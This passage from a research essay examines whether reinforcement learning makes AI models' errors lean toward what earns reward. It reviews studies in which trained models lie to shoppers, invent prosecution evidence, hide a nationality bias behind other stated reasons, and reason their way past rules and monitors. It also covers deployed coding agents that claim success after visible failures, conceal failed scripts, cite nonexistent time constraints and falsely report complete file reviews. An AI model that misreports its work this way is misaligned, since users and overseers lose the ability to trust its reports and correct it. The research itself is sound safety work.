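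The same problem applies to the coding agent. Suppose 80% of the unclear logs it saw in training came from clean runs, and today's log is equally likely after a clean run or a partial one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a clean run is still 80%. If the agent has to choose one answer, its best guess on such logs is always "clean", so all of its errors on them will be favourable. This would happen even if its grader had rewarded only accuracy. Since a good reasoner can make one-sided errors, a record of them is not enough on its own to show that reward shaped the agent's beliefs.

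### An experiment that removes the effect of prior beliefs

If Ana had thought it exactly 50% likely that the policy works, the calculation above would have returned 50% whatever the study found. Its finding would have told her nothing about its quality. The economist Michael Thaler turned this fact into an experiment. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, nine of them on politically charged topics. For example, the US rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. What was it in 2016, at the end of his presidency? (It was 53.)

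Each person gave a guess that they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message about whether the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came at random from "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong, and the person had to estimate the chance that it came from True News. Accurate guesses and estimates raised their chance of winning $10.

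Thaler models the estimate as a sum. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and in his model

log-odds after the message = log-odds before + evidence + φ × motive.

The evidence term measures how much more likely the message is to come from True News than from Fake News. The motive term measures how much the person would prefer the message to be true, and φ is their susceptibility to these preferences, which is zero for a perfect Bayesian. In an ordinary study, an observer sees only the total and can't tell which term changed it. In Thaler's experiment, the evidence term is zero because the person has already said "above" and "below" are equally likely. If people trust one message more than the other, something other than the evidence must be responsible.

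Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed attention and comprehension checks. Those who preferred one party rated messages that suited that party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, was between these two levels. A replication a year later gave the same main results.

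On political topics, people also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News. Fake News always pushes people further from the truth, since it tells anyone whose guess is too high that the answer is higher still. The direction of a person's error therefore helped predict which new message they would wrongly trust. This did not happen on neutral topics. The result supports treating motivated errors as a separate category, because it is evidence that they help predict future errors in a way that other errors do not.

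Thaler asked half of the participants to guess the answer again, to test whether they had rated messages that favored their party as true only to show support, without believing them. Their second guesses moved further in their party's direction. If they had only been expressing support, their first guesses would already have reflected it.

Another explanation is harder to exclude: people may have guessed hastily at first, then thought more when the message appeared and remembered more facts that suited their party. Thaler found that they spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 seconds against 14.8). This is evidence against their having thought longer about good news, but it doesn't show what they were thinking about. Thaler also could not assign people a political party, so he had to assume which answers each side would prefer. Still, the experiment is strong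 evidence that motives bias judgment on average.

### Errors in published statistics

Like coding agents, researchers who publish statistics report on their own work, and they usually gain from a favourable result. Their errors are unusually easy to check. A psychology paper typically reports a test statistic and a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. Anyone can recalculate p from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number related to the sample size. If a paper reports "p < .05" for a t statistic of 1.98 with 28 degrees of freedom, the correct value is about .06, so the result is not significant.

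Bakker and Wicherts (2011), in *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals*, checked 281 articles and found that around 18% of the statistical results were wrong. Around 15% of the articles contained at least one error that changed a result from significant to non-significant or the reverse, and the errors were often in line with the expectations of the articles' researchers. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program to check more than 250,000 p-values. One paper in eight contained an error that may have changed a conclusion, and such errors were more common among p-values reported as significant than among those reported as non-significant.

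Errors can lean in researchers' favour for several reasons. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* lists typing mistakes, misread output and, in some cases, deliberate misreporting. Even random errors could produce this pattern if researchers, like coding agents, recheck unwelcome results more often than welcome ones. Journals' preference for significant results could then remove some of the remaining unfavourable errors.

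Suppose that, of a hundred errors that change a conclusion, 80 favour the authors' hypothesis and 20 go against it. If random slips go both ways equally often and nobody corrects them selectively, they account for the 20 unfavourable errors and about 20 of the favourable ones. Something else must explain the other 60. A favourable error picked at random then has a 60 in 80 chance of being one of those, but the paper doesn't show whether it is, or whether its author lied, misread the output or failed to check. Bakker and Wicherts contacted authors to learn how the errors had arisen. Asking can uncover a typing mistake, but if Kunda is right, an author who misread the output because of what they hoped to find would sincerely describe the error as a slip.

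### How reinforcement could reach beliefs

None of these studies explains why a mind would let its wishes affect its beliefs. Scott Alexander offers a hypothesis in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who is mauled after visiting a place full of lions should become less likely to plan such visits. The brain learns this by reinforcement, weakening whatever led to a worse outcome than expected. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If the visual cortex learned in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and the person would be eaten. Alexander infers that some brain regions choose behaviour and learn from pleasure and pain, while others track the truth and are mostly shielded from pleasure and pain.

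Some activities are partly behaviour and partly a way of finding something out, such as turning to look at a yellowish blob. People who suspect that they are behind on their taxes may dread opening the program that would show them. Alexander speculates that thinking about taxes or politics is so new to the brain that part of it ends up in regions that reinforcement can train. If reinforcement controlled such thinking completely, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done despite letters to the contrary, but even 5% control could teach them not to check.

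Alexander's hypothesis is untested and has rivals. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an online essay, proposes that a short-sighted planner in the brain searches for thoughts that will get past a far-sighted one, as when someone playing a computer game at 10 pm decides that bedtime can wait half an hour. A commenter replied that no special explanation is needed, because a mind that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn to avoid unpleasant ones. Hutmacher and colleagues mention experiments in which people showed similar biases in simple reward-learning tasks unrelated to their self-image. This fits Alexander's hypothesis, but researchers don't yet know whether the two kinds of bias share a mechanism.

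The mechanism is easier to imagine in a language model than in a brain. The same network reads the log and writes the report, and reinforcement learning can usually adjust the parts used for either task. A model has no obvious counterpart to a shielded visual cortex. Accurate reading is protected because earning reward often depends on it, for instance when the model has to find a bug in order to fix it. That protection is weakest at the end of a task, when the log's only remaining use is in deciding what to report.

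Alexander's tax example also suggests that training might produce unsupported claims more readily than reward-shaped beliefs, the other form of reward-correlated error. An agent that never opens the test output is like the person who avoids the tax program, and any claim it makes about the results is unsupported. To acquire a reward-shaped belief, it would have to open the output and misread it. Reinforcement acts directly on choices such as whether to open a file, so avoidance may be easier to learn.

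### What carries over to models

Psychologists have to compare people who already differ, as Thaler did, or create a mild motive for the length of an experiment, because they can't raise the same person twice with opposite wishes. But an experimenter can train two identical copies of a model under opposite rewards, as Howe and Carroll did. Any difference in the copies' later conclusions about the same log must then come from their training.

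Training can change a model's expectations along with anything that resembles a motive. If one of two copies of a model is rewarded for reporting success, it may behave differently during training, see more clean runs, and correctly learn to expect them. To rule this out, the experimenter has to show both copies the same mix of logs and vary only how their reports are scored. If the copies then report differently on new logs, the reward determined the direction of the difference, whether or not either copy had a motive.

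## Experiments that change the reward and watch the errors

Training experiments can directly test whether reward causes the errors it correlates with, because researchers can change what earns a high score while keeping the model, prompts and training method fixed.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a model's statements to follow the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed why training on human preferences can make models agree more with what users already think. They show that the direction of the change depends on whether agreement and reward go together in the answers the model gave before training. If a model makes some claim with probability q before training, a small amount of training shifts that probability roughly in proportion to

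q(1 − q) × (average reward with the claim − average reward without it).

The claim "all tests pass" becomes more common if reports containing it score higher on average than other reports, and rarer if they score lower. Whether the claim is true matters only if it affects the grader's scores, and the model's beliefs do not appear in the formula. The formula implies that training barely affects claims that are rare to begin with, because the factor q(1 − q) is 0.16 for a claim that appears in 20% of answers, about 0.01 for one that appears in 1%, and zero for one that the model never makes.

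### A shopping assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues measured a shift of this kind in *Machine Bullshit*, using a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see the prices of three options. An AI assistant has a table of each product's features and advises the customer. The researchers varied only the cheapest option's entry for the requested feature. The product had the feature in the Positive condition, lacked it in the Negative condition, and had no specified entry in the Unknown condition. Testing 1,200 scenarios in all three conditions gave 3,600 test cases.

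The researchers ran the language model Llama-3-8b on these cases before and after reinforcement learning with customer satisfaction as the reward. The trained version came from the group's earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model simulated the customer and chose the better of two conversations. A judging model then sorted the assistant's statements about the feature into three types. The table below gives the share of each type before and after training.

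| Condition | Claims the product has the feature | Claims the product lacks it | Expresses uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87.5% → 97.8% | 3.7% → 1.2% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 16.8% → 5.8% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Negative | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

The Unknown condition shows the direction of the errors most clearly. Before training, the model made groundless favourable and unfavourable claims almost equally often. Afterwards, the favourable ones outnumbered the unfavourable ones by about fifteen to one. General carelessness would have increased both kinds, but the unfavourable claims became rarer. A second model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. Its groundless favourable claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% in the Unknown condition, and its false favourable claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9% in the Negative condition. The training also made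 Llama-3-8b more accurate in the Positive condition, where the favourable claim was true.

Liang and colleagues call the favourable claims in both the Unknown and the Negative condition deceptive, but the two kinds of claim differ. In the Unknown condition, the favourable claims are unsupported, because the table showed that the information was missing. Before training, the model usually reported this. In the Negative condition, the table listed the feature as absent, so a claim that the product has it is a lie under the rule that Hollinsworth and colleagues use for clear evidence in a model's context.

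Training could also have shaped the model's beliefs in either condition, by teaching it to misread the table. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice question and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They found that its beliefs had changed much less than its claims, and concluded that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. The experiment is strong evidence that reward can produce lies and unsupported claims that lean in a chosen direction, but it does not show that reward shaped the model's beliefs.

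After training, the assistant in the same study also did more "paltering", which means using true statements to give a false impression. Paltering also harmed customers' decisions more, lowering a customer's result by about 0.49 before training and about 0.89 afterwards, on a scale where buying a product without the required feature scores −1. An assistant that uses true statements to avoid an unwelcome fact has probably not misread that fact.

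However, the multiple-choice check has a weakness. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a different study for comparing a model's original answer with its later answer to a simpler question, arguing that the later answer does not establish what the model believed when it gave the first. Similarly, a model in the shop might read the table correctly in a quiz but favourably while advising a customer, just as a coding agent might read a log correctly only when success earns nothing.

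The *RLHS* study also trained models under a different reward, which provides the comparison needed for a causal claim. In that version, the simulated customer chose a product and saw whether it met the requirement before giving feedback. When feedback came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose through training while the customers' real benefit fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. When feedback came after the outcome, both rose. In one example, no television on offer had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the model trained on delayed feedback said that none did.

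This comparison makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning on shopping conversations produces false claims regardless of the reward. The comparison doesn't fully reverse the reward, because the delayed feedback favoured accuracy rather than pessimism. If the reward causes the favourable lean, rewarding accuracy should remove it without creating an unfavourable one, and the results are consistent with this.

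The effect of immediate feedback also spread beyond shopping. After training, the model did worse than before on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Since the model had nothing to sell there, some of its beliefs may have changed. It could equally have become more willing to give whatever answer sounded pleasing, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

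### What the Bullshit Index measures

Liang and colleagues also wanted a single number for how far a model's claims depart from its beliefs. Their Bullshit Index uses two quantities for each statement: the probability p that the model gives to its being true, and the model's explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. It can be calculated as

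r = (m₁ − m₀) / σ × √(s(1 − s)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average beliefs in the statements that the model claims are true and false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and s is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

Suppose a coding agent reports on four test runs. Its beliefs that the runs passed are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and it reports the first two as passes and the others as failures. Then m₁ is 0.85, m₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and s is 0.5, so r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If the agent instead reports the first and third runs as passes, r falls to about 0.14 and the index rises to about 0.86, because the reports now depend little on the beliefs. If it reports the opposite of its beliefs, r is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01. Systematic lying therefore also gives a low index, and Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to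 distinguish it from sincerity.

The index is meant to separate two kinds of hallucination, or confident fabrication by a model. It is low for an honest-mistake hallucination, where the model's claim follows its inaccurate belief, and high for a bullshit hallucination, where the model makes a claim without regard to what it believes. Training on customer satisfaction raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

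The index does not compare the agent's beliefs with the facts. In the example, it would still be 0.01 if the first two runs had both failed, or if training had taught the agent to misread exactly those two logs. It therefore counts a reward-shaped belief as an honest mistake. A developer who relied on it could train away every report that departs from the agent's beliefs, see an index near zero, and still receive reports that overstate success.

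A high index also doesn't always mean indifference. Suppose the agent reports a pass whenever it thinks a pass is more than 15% likely. It would report the first three runs as passes and the fourth as a failure, which gives an index of about 0.35. Its reports still depend on its beliefs, but it requires much less confidence to report a pass. Something like this may have happened in the shop, where training increased explicit claims most when the model's belief was low. The result is equally misleading for a customer, but it suggests that the model still uses evidence and now requires less of it.

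Very high values need similar caution. Liang and colleagues report an index of 0.987 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a separate set of scenarios, where they kept only those with an unfavourable fact that the assistant should disclose. If a model's beliefs hardly vary across such scenarios, there is little variation for a correlation to measure, and this alone can make the index high.

### Training copies in opposite directions

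Two studies come closer to a full reversal of the reward. In one, by Howe and Carroll, four copies of a small model learned opposite preferences about risk and about waiting, then had to follow written principles that went against their training. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored each one 1 or 0 depending on which option the answer recommended. Training used the best and worst answers, and the models usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds.

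A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the copies' written reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46. During training, the ratings moved steadily toward "motivated", whichever option the reward favoured. Small models that monitored the reasoning for violations also became more likely to accept it.

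A fifth model earned reward for complying with harmful requests, and its reasoning about a rule changed during training. After one round, it described a request for ways to buy illegal drugs without getting caught as harmful. After four rounds, given the same request and the same principle of harmlessness, it argued that the request did not explicitly promote hate or harm and so did not directly violate the principle. If the later model believed this argument, the reward had shaped its belief about what the principle required.

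Howe and Carroll distinguish a model that says what it thinks from one that "thinks what it wants to think", and they allow that a model could sincerely believe its distorted reasoning. Their main instructions make this hard to judge because they told the model to state its preferred choice, explain how each principle supported that choice, and explain how the choice fulfilled any principle that seemed to conflict with it. A model that obeyed would have written a one-sided defence whatever it believed. With stricter instructions that didn't ask for such a defence, the models obeyed the principles more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary between runs.

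The online study *Do models say what they learn?* trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to act as a loan officer. Its instructions were to judge whether applicants were likely to repay, but it was rewarded for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, its recommendations matched this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its answers, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, and typically only when summarising the application.

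The model changed its assessment of everything else. In one pair of applications, a Canadian and an American had the same age, job, education, income of $63,265 and expenses of $64,355. For the Canadian, the model called the shortfall "a minor concern". For the American, it treated the same $1,090 as a sign of financial strain and a high risk of default. When the researchers reversed the reward to favour Americans, the results were essentially the same in the other direction. The causal reading predicts this pattern, since only the reward determined which applicants got the favourable assessment.

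The researchers then tested whether the written assessment affected the decision. They took 1,200 answers that did not mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly relying on what it had written. A commenter objected that the model had probably decided based on the nationality before it started reasoning, and then used the text to store the result. Two further tests give this objection some support. When the model could add to the fixed reasoning, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% stayed the same.

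Another run rewarded the model for approving applicants who spent more than they earned and rejecting those who didn't. The trained model subtracted correctly, but it called a yearly surplus of $90 too small to support a loan and a deficit of $940 "not significant". The reward had reversed how the model weighed the figures without changing how it read them. This resembles Kunda's account, in which people choose the rules of inference that suit them.

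It is still unclear whether the loan officer held a false belief about any applicant. If it treated the training labels as a record of who repays, then "Canadians repay" was a reasonable conclusion from its evidence, and its error was an ordinary one caused by misleading data. Its explanations are easier to classify as misreports, because they misdescribed the reasons for its decisions. The researchers suggest that the true explanation never appeared because the model never justified a decision by nationality before training, so training had no such explanation to reinforce (q was zero in the earlier formula). This would account for the omission even if the model had no motive to conceal the bias.

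### Experiments that track beliefs

To find a reward-shaped belief, an experimenter has to measure what a model believes as well as what it reports. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, using puzzles in which a model gathers evidence before it answers. In one puzzle, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the model may lift cups one at a time before naming one. On each turn, it first lists the answers it still considers possible. The researchers can compare this list with the answers the evidence allows, which the simulator can compute exactly.

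On some turns, the evidence was insufficient and the model had itself written that several answers were still possible. Before the new training, the models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the task. These answers are almost pure examples of unsupported claims, since the model had just written that it didn't know. But a guess about a cup, like an invented birthday, isn't biased toward good news.

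Rewarding only correct final answers lowered accuracy slightly on average. It also scores a lucky guess as highly as a justified answer, so Sin and colleagues based the reward on the evidence instead. Suppose the model has lifted cups 1 and 3, and the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting another cup then scores about 0, while naming cup 4 scores about −7.4, even if the cylinder is there. After training on this reward, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where they had too little evidence and had themselves written down several possible answers.

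The models did not get correspondingly better at reading the evidence. On new games of the kind used in training, the share of turns with an exactly correct line rose from 47.8% to 60.3% for one model but fell from 46.8% to 41.0% and from 48.4% to 45.5% for the other two. Reward had a much larger effect on when the models answered than on how well they understood what they had seen. This agrees with the shop results and with the suggestion from Alexander's tax example that reinforcement changes choices more easily than perception.

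However, in situations that the models reached both before and after training, with several answers still open, the trained models were less likely to write a single answer on the line too early. This held in all nine combinations of model and task, even though the reward had never scored the line. Training strengthened each turn as a whole, so rewarding cautious actions also seems to have made the models' statements of belief more cautious. If caution can spread this way, a reward for confident reports might also spread overconfidence, though this experiment did not test that.

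The nearest evidence for such an effect comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), in which Wei, Desai and colleagues trained two small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three speeches, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. Against a juror whose starting probability was 10%, the prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps.

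Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models recognised these fabrications as false. They showed the model the evidence list from a case and asked whether a statement was true. One case concerned a killing in 1804, after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith, and the model had to assess the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The researchers tested versions of the model from several stages of training on fabrications from several stages.

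Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which suggests that the prosecutors had become bolder. But later versions of the model were worse at recognising the same fabrications from the same evidence, so the difference must come from the training. All versions did worse when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was deception and some was hallucination, in which the model failed to recognise its own invention.

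This is what we would expect if the reward had shaped the model's beliefs, but other explanations remain. The model had to answer "true" or "false", so it had to guess even if it recognised that the evidence was inconclusive. Training may also have made the models more likely to accept any statement, including those that help the defence. Their judgement would then have got worse without leaning toward the reward. And if false beliefs had been the main cause of the fabrications, teaching the models to recognise fabrications should have made them fabricate less. Wei and colleagues tried this and found that better recognition alone did not reliably lead to more honest persuasion.

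Other experiments suggest that training can change beliefs, though they did not use a reward of this kind. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to respond like a person talking to a counsellor. When the models later acted as ordinary assistants, the beliefs behind those responses persisted at 44% to 88% of their original strength. They also affected unrelated tasks. For example, models with negative beliefs were about 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that training a model on example answers changed what it said but barely changed what it represented as true, while some other kinds of training changed both. Reward-shaped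 beliefs are therefore possible in principle, but a change in a model's statements is weak evidence that its beliefs have changed.

Reward can also affect a model's errors through what the model currently expects the grader to want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes changing only this belief, by training the model on synthetic documents, and then comparing its behaviour under opposite beliefs. This method could help separate two explanations of the coding agent's claim that "all tests pass". If the agent starts reporting failures once it believes that graders prefer them, its reports depend on what it thinks graders prefer. If it keeps misreading unclear logs as successes, the bias towards success has become part of how it interprets the logs, as a reward-shaped belief requires.

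An experimenter could run an even more direct test with the Old Bailey cases by training one copy of a model to win convictions and another to win acquittals. The experimenter would then question both copies outside the trial about the same unsupported statements, allowing the answer "the evidence does not settle this." If the first copy mostly accepted statements that hurt the defendant and the second mostly accepted those that helped, reward would have changed what they took the evidence to show. If both accepted more statements of every kind, the training would have made them worse judges in general, and the ordinary-error view would describe their mistakes well enough.

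## The direction of errors in deployed agents' reports

The training experiments mostly used small models whose rewards the researchers had chosen. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a deployed agent's training rewarded, so they have to infer it from the agent's reports.

### Agents that oversell their work

In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. The agents regularly oversold their work, left out failures and made up reasons to stop early. Greenblatt expects these problems to be rarer in ordinary programming, where a person follows the work closely.

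In one case, an agent ran an existing script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported only that the task was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the agent knew that the script had failed. This looks more like concealment than a reward-correlated error.

A second case is harder to classify. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The agent did not make the program interruptible and ran no new tests, and the existing tests passed only because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the agent described the leftover functions as an "additive approach" that preserved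 compatibility.

In other cases, Greenblatt required agents to have a second AI review their work before they stopped. When the reviewer pointed out missing parts, the agents sometimes cited "time constraints" that did not exist. Greenblatt finds it hard to tell whether agents believe such excuses. When questioned, the model said it had been looking for a reason to stop, but Greenblatt gives this answer little more weight than another AI's reading of the transcript.

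Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suggests it comes from a jumble of drives and heuristics that did well in training, combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation. Greenblatt mainly blames poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. For example, agents tended to skip the parts of a task where they were most likely to fail visibly, and Greenblatt guesses that training had rewarded this. But Greenblatt describes these explanations as guesses and "psychologizing", and isn't sure that the listed failures are more than innocent mistakes that a more capable model would stop making.

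Greenblatt had written that a human colleague who behaved this way would seem pathologically dishonest, but some readers thought limited capability explained much of the behavior. One replied that a manager who sees a hundred junior programmers make the same beginner's mistake doesn't conclude that they are all dishonest. This is a fair objection to the charge of dishonesty, but a mistake that a hundred people share still has a common cause, and for copies of one model that cause could be the reward.

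Another reader thought the term "subconscious drives" understated the problem, because the agents behave as one would expect if they were trying as hard as they could to do whatever training would have rewarded. But outsiders don't know what training rewarded, and if they infer it from the agents' behavior, the behavior will always fit this explanation.

Cases where the rewarded answer is probably bad news are more informative. A reader who runs an application-security company said that when agents search code for vulnerabilities and there are none to find, they report harmless features as security problems. A reward for findings could explain this error, but general optimism can't. Greenblatt similarly observes that agents that fail often blame obstacles outside their control, and may declare a difficult but achievable result impossible. A simple count would record that false claim of impossibility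 as a false report of failure, although it excuses the agent. Errors that overstate success are therefore not always the same as errors that favor reward, and published counts mostly measure the former.

### How an honest agent could always report success

Even a complete tally of false successes and false failures can mislead. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 800. If it misjudges 5% of its successes and 5% of its failures, it will wrongly report success on 10 of the 200 failures and failure on 40 of the 800 successes. Most of its errors are false reports of failure only because it has more successes to misjudge.

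Now suppose that the agent can't inspect its work. It knows only that it succeeds 80% of the time, and it has to answer "success" or "failure" for each task. Its best guess is always "success", which over 1,000 tasks produces 200 false successes and no false failures. This agent is honest, but all of its errors are favorable.

An agent with a mediocre way of checking its work may also report success every time. Suppose it fails 200 of 1,000 tasks and its check is right 79% of the time. The check will indicate failure after 158 of the failed tasks, but also after 168 of the 800 successful ones. Success is slightly more likely even when the check indicates failure, so the agent should report success. If the check is right 81% of the time, it will indicate failure after 162 failed tasks and 152 successful ones, so the agent should report failure when the check indicates it.

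| What the agent has to go on | False successes | False failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 80% success rate | 200 | 0 |
| A check that is right 79% of the time | 200 | 0 |
| A check that is right 81% of the time | 38 | 152 |
| A check that is right 95% of the time | 10 | 40 |

None of these agents prefers good news. A small improvement in the check reverses the direction of their errors but barely changes how many they make.

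The example depends on making the agent answer, since an honest agent with no evidence would otherwise say it didn't know. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) suggests that this condition matters in practice. It tested what six models reported after a tool had visibly failed, and they falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses. Among the first three models, the rate was 85.0% when the prompt forced a choice and close to zero when it was neutral. The tasks also differed between prompts, so forced choice may not account for the whole gap. These false reports are harder to excuse than the error in the example, because the models could see the failure and so had much better evidence than a base rate.

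### Counts that include both kinds of error

One recent study comes close to the 80% example. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the model Qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks, such as brightening an image on a slide and saving the result. The agent solved 290 of them, or 80.3%. It claimed success in 331 runs, and 64 of those claims were false. The component that carried out the tasks never declared failure, though it could. An honest agent that knew only its success rate would have produced 71 false successes and no false failures.

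But this agent had more information, including the length of its run. Its claims of success were right 88% of the time when it finished within ten steps and only 41% when it took more than fifty. Taking length into account, its best guess after more than fifty steps would have been failure. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible and then reported that the task was done.

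The instructions probably contributed. Kumar and colleagues told the agent to reserve "fail" for unrecoverable errors and not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. Seven impossible tasks passed that check. In four of them, the agent worked out that the task was impossible but deferred to the check, and the prompt explains those four false reports at least as well as training does.

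The base rate is a worse explanation for the errors of agents that usually fail. On the same 361 tasks, a smaller model called UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved about 31%. Based on that rate alone, the best guess would have been failure every time, but the model claimed success 214 times and was wrong in 118 of them. It also declared failure 142 times. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability had removed the willingness to report trouble, although the two agents also differ in many other ways.

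Stronger evidence comes from Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. One of its two benchmarks, AppWorld, has coding agents handle email, payments and shopping in simulated apps, then record "success" or "fail" in a database. A program checks the outcome separately. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o. Advani analysed only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, and their published totals imply the following:

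| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recorded "success" | 589 | 1,425 |
| Agent recorded "fail" | 0 | 454 |

Only about 24% of these runs succeeded. An honest agent relying on that base rate would have recorded "fail" every time, giving 589 false failures and no false successes. All the actual errors were false successes, so neither the base rate nor evenly distributed misjudgement explains them.

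These errors could still have a cause other than reward. Two other agent designs in the benchmark recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so the word may partly be a standard way of ending a task. Rechecking unwelcome results could also have removed false failures from the final count. Or the agents may simply have overestimated their success rate. Advani also found that agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest, which would fit this explanation.

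Not every model errs toward claiming success. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in simulated houses, where a model might have to turn on a lamp and then report that it had finished. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the required result in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4% and 39.9%. But Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes and InternVL in only 17.4%, largely because InternVL often reached the goal and kept going until it ran out of steps. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often reported something false. A model that doesn't report a success hasn't reported a failure, but it loses credit it earned. Chen and colleagues do not infer an internal cause from any of these outcomes.

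### Counts that include only overstatement

Most studies of newer agents can't show which direction of error is more common, because they count only one. In Advani's other benchmark, which simulates customer service, agents falsely claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed conversations, admitted failure in 753 and were unclear in 361. Advani did not classify the final messages of the 8,146 successful conversations, so any false reports of failure there went uncounted. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A gap that large suggests that differences between the models matter as well as the tasks, but those differences could be in accuracy as easily as in rewards.

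In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and checked which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent left at least one file unopened. Agents admitted the gap in 152 of those 774 runs, failed to mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a full review in 409. The table shows the results for the eight proprietary models, each with 100 runs except Gemini, which has 40 because it refused three of the five tasks.

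| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |

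All runs that opened every file went into one category, whatever the agent said about them, so an agent that wrongly apologised for skipping files would not appear as an error. Even so, the base rate is a poor explanation for false claims of a complete review, because only about a third of the reviews were complete and the agents' own records listed the files they had opened. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often an agent misled the user about an incomplete review, which counts against the view that the problem will disappear as models become more capable.

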